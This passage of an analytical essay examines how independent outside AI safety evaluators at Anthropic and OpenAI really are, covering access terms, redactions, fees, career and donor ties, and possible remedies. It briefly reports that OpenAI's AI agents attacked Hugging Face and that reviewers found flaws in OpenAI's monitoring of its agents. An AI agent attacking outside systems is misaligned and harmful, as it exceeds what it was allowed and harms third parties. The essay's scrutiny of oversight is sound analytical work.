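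The table compares the arrangements as they stood at the beginning of December. "Unclear" means that the public terms don't settle the point.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Access | Duration | Redactions | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Ongoing | Narrow categories set in advance | METR, which can dispute redactions publicly |
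| SecureBio at Anthropic | Unclear | One chapter of a Risk Report | One review, perhaps more | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited than METR's | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic can probably approve or refuse |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear | Agreed claims, models and periods | Four months | Confidential information, but not findings for being unfavourable | Apollo, except for unconfirmed staff statements |
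| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | One training run, and monitoring | Two assessments | Confidential information | METR, after redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Unclear | Tests of alignment | Unclear | Confidential information | Transluce, after redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | Model internals during training | Unclear | Confidential information | Goodfire, though it reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

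### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have "very narrow scopes" and that only two seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can speak freely only to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR report.

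OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in four credible organisations, but concludes that the company has not met Altman's commitment. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator, and did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

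The critics are right that the wording is inaccurate, because Apollo can talk only to approved staff, about agreed subjects, for four months, and an employee's access isn't limited in this way. The narrower arrangement isn't necessarily less useful. Apollo has specific claims to test and can ask for the relevant records, whereas a team with general access might spend months finding out where to look. But evaluators with narrow access can't uncover a problem that nobody thought to put in the agreement.

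OpenAI had also dismissed three safety employees, who later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI's reply to NPR defended the new programme but did not address the dismissals. The employees' concern doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them because of it, and a former employee may judge the company harshly for other reasons. But whatever OpenAI's reasons, staff who saw colleagues dismissed may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

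### The negotiations over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for more control in private than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic had softened its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one of them.

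Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Neither reply rules out the demands Reuters described, because Anthropic denied only that the description fit "all" of its discussions, and OpenAI denied only that it wanted approval over the "full" text. However, the sources were anonymous and may have hoped publicity would help them in the negotiations.

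The companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, since embedded staff could carry valuable methods to a rival, even by accident. But evaluators often can't judge the risk without the facts that a company most wants to hide.

For about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

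Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would give other developers a roadmap and so increase the danger, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said this assessment was separate from the pledge to admit embedded evaluators. His argument for the redactions is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic commercially, as he acknowledged. Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on METR's standing, much as Roman judges relied on the standing of jurists.

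METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it was treating its threshold for AI-accelerated research as reached. METR may have influenced that decision, though Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be close to the threshold.

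OpenAI gave evaluators less freedom that summer. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review how OpenAI monitored its own AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it fixed all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. The November agreements are a clear improvement, at least for Apollo, which can explain how redactions affected its conclusions.

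### Fees and business partnerships

Evaluators can have reasons besides a fee to please a developer. Anthropic pays Accenture, which was already its business partner. In December 2025 the two companies announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on Claude and help other businesses use it.

The partnership probably matters more than the fee. Accenture has thousands of clients, so it could afford to lose one evaluation contract. But it earns money by helping clients adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would make that harder. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could meet those criteria and still have a good reason to want Claude to do well. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators "are only useful if people can trust what they report",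 which was also true of the auditors in Gujarat.

METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it takes no compensation for assessing their risks. It does accept significant free use of their models, for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Some free access is unavoidable, because an evaluator needs to use a model to test it. Free use for other research is closer to a payment in kind, because METR would otherwise have to pay for the access or do less research.

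Goodfire's position is harder to classify. OpenAI says Goodfire's assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve its models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests independence, although Goodfire may hope for another bid.

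A developer that funds an evaluation can also influence who knows that it paid. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had funded it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model's score. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was paying.

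Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. In April 2025 Epoch published its own score of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI released. The two tests differed in several ways, including the problems they used, so the lower score doesn't prove that the first was wrong. But Epoch was evidently willing to publish a figure that embarrassed its funder. The late disclosure was still harmful, because for six weeks readers had no reason to ask whether OpenAI had already seen the problems.

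### Dependence on future access

An evaluator that refuses fees still needs developers to give it access. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators with this privileged access know "that it comes at a cost".

METR and Redwood said they had worried that their report on an OpenAI incident might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and that this worry shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. The two groups had investigated at OpenAI's offices after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. They planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They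 then changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Reuters reports that they stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed.

That was an unusually candid admission. The motive was not selfish, since the public would learn less if a harsh report made every developer refuse the next investigation. But the effect on readers is much the same as if the evaluators had been protecting a fee. The report was gentler than it would have been if OpenAI had been required to let them in, and readers can't tell by how much.

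An evaluator with deep access to only two developers is in much the same position as the auditor in the earlier example, which got half its business from one client. Even if neither developer pays the evaluator, it depends on each for half of its most valuable work. Redactions make this worse by lowering the chance that anyone will catch a lenient judgement.

According to Reuters, the companies considered barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on its only host. Anthropic's solution, separating the embedded team from the rest of METR, carries less of this risk.

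Developers also have something to lose by dropping an evaluator. After such public pledges, Anthropic could hardly expel METR unnoticed. But it could more easily narrow the next assessment, answer questions slowly or give more work to a friendlier evaluator, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish these from ordinary business decisions.

### Personal and career ties

METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". At the time, it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted staff from AI developers. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would be considered to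 have a conflict of interest.

Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, so his article doesn't cover METR's publication rights. Those rights prevent Anthropic from vetoing a finding, but an evaluator could still be reluctant to write one that would hurt a friend.

Evaluators' career ties to AI companies also create conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one of the evaluators in METR's study of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, according to METR's own disclosures. He also describes a METR researcher who contributed to a report assessing OpenAI and other companies soon after leaving OpenAI. The researcher's former job doesn't appear in the report's conflict-of-interest checklist.

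The field is small, and people who understand frontier models often learned how they work at the companies that build them. Excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at a developer might leave few competent evaluators. But this shortage doesn't justify letting someone assess a company while discussing a job there. METR could have moved that evaluator to other work until the talks were over.

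Embedding will probably create new ties, since evaluators will spend months sharing an office with the people they assess. They may still report problems. Engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant reported the operators they worked beside, but those engineers could complain to a regulator with the power to close the plant.

### Donors and investors with stakes in AI

METR relies on donations but refuses any that employees of frontier developers make or direct. The rule doesn't cover investors. METR's listed sources of support include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor in its first funding round, announced in 2021, and Schmidt as another participant.

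Bak-Coleman considers this pattern typical. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support the evaluators, while staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the groups that inspected those companies. He also applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest: whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

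He doesn't give an example of a donor changing a report, and says his argument is about the structure and how the public sees it, not anyone's intentions. It is hard to know whether a donor would prefer a favorable report or a critical one. Tallinn has warned about the dangers of AI for many years, and may support evaluators because he wants them to find problems. A donor with shares in several developers would also gain little from a report that flattered one of them. Donors are more likely to influence evaluators indirectly. Evaluators who share their donors' view of which risks matter will find it easier to raise money, and risks that don't interest donors may get less attention.

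Investors can have a stake in the evaluator as well as in the developer. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. If Anthropic still holds its shares, one developer partly owns a company that is examining its main rival from the inside. Public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a stake could tempt an evaluator to be too harsh, or make OpenAI reluctant to share sensitive information.

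### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter on embedded evaluation in September 2026. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The letter calls for evaluators who are "meaningfully independent", control their own findings, have broad access, and are protected from retaliation. Developers do not have to agree to these terms, so the letter is itself voluntary guidance. But its signatories include people whose respect AI researchers value, and evaluators who all insist on the same terms can bargain better than a single evaluator who could be replaced by a rival.

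METR made a more detailed proposal in October. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's agreement with METR seems to meet much of this, but the restricted conversations Apollo had with OpenAI staff fall well short of private interviews.

The Forum also has a standard for evaluators, AEF-1. Under it, the company that makes an AI system must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares a competitor holds in the evaluator. It must also state whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the company or a direct competitor.

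After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved with the Forum pointed him to AEF-1 as evidence that they took independence seriously. He found gaps in it. Its question about employment covers only current jobs, so an evaluator who left the company last week, or who has an offer from it, can answer no. The standard allows a competitor to control an evaluator if the evaluator discloses the competitor's shares. It has no way to deal with evaluators' hope of future access, and donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

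Other fields have closed some of these gaps. The scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a drug's competitor discuss a guideline but not vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1 could easily adopt both rules. Bak-Coleman's examples also suggest that a checklist can miss possible conflicts of interest even when evaluators answer it honestly. METR correctly recorded that nobody on its team was also working for Anthropic, and readers learned of the job talks only because METR disclosed them separately.

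### Testing the remedies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale for how much an audit can establish. Its four "AI Assurance Levels" range from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are much closer to the bottom of this scale. METR's role at Anthropic is continuous but still relies on Anthropic's cooperation. A common scale would help the public see that two companies with "independent evaluators" may have accepted very different degrees of scrutiny.

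A level of assurance indicates how thorough an audit is but does not show who benefits from its result, so the paper includes an appendix on alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor. The table compares several remedies, and its last two rows adapt the reforms tested in Gujarat.

| Remedy | Fees and partnerships | Future access | Personal and career ties | Donors and investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
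| Evaluator takes no company money | Removes fees, but perhaps not free services | No effect | No effect | Makes donors more important |
| Disclosure under AEF-1 | Reveals them | Little effect | Misses recent jobs and job offers | Reveals competitors' shares, but not donors' |
| Waiting periods and withdrawal from conflicted work | Could exclude business partners | No effect | Reduces career ties, and friendships if the rules cover them | Could exclude evaluators that a competitor partly owns |
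| Right to publish and dispute redactions | Limits direct pressure | Helps only while access lasts | Little effect | Little effect |
| Outside body assigns and pays evaluators | Removes fees, but not other business | Removes most of the pressure if companies must accept the choice | No effect without further rules | Makes donations unnecessary |
| Second team rechecks a sample | Makes leniency riskier | Makes leniency riskier | Catches some bias | Catches some bias |

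METR takes no fees from developers, which avoids the conflict of interest that worried reformers of credit ratings, where the company being rated pays the rater. But METR still depends on developers for access and on donors for money. Having an outside body assign evaluators does more than any other single remedy, as long as developers can't refuse the evaluator they are assigned. If they could, the outside body would have to choose evaluators they liked.

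Random assignment would also be harder in AI than in Gujarat, because so few organisations have the necessary skills. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If only five groups could assess a frontier model and three had ties to its developer, the body assigning evaluators would have only two to choose from. Training more evaluators would therefore make every other remedy work better. A central fund would too, because it could support new organisations that had neither rich donors nor developers as clients.

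Having a second group recheck an evaluator's work would be quicker to introduce. Suppose METR based a conclusion about Anthropic on 40 internal documents that the public couldn't see. A second group, under the same confidentiality rules, could read eight of them, chosen at random, and report only whether it agreed with METR's reading. Readers would no longer have to rely on one organisation's word, and Anthropic would reveal nothing more to the public. The second group would need different donors and few friends in common with the first, or it might repeat the same mistakes.

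California's legislators have considered giving some of these ideas legal force. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and withdraw the designation if a body's independence from the industry was compromised. Certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits. But developers could still choose among the designated bodies, so a lenient one might attract the most business, and the safeguard would depend on the attorney general noticing. AB 1405, as first proposed that year, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency before doing audits under state law, and given the public a way to report misconduct. Auditors who can lose the right to work have more to fear from exposure, though that threat alone did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat. Like SB 813, the bill left companies to choose their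 own auditors.
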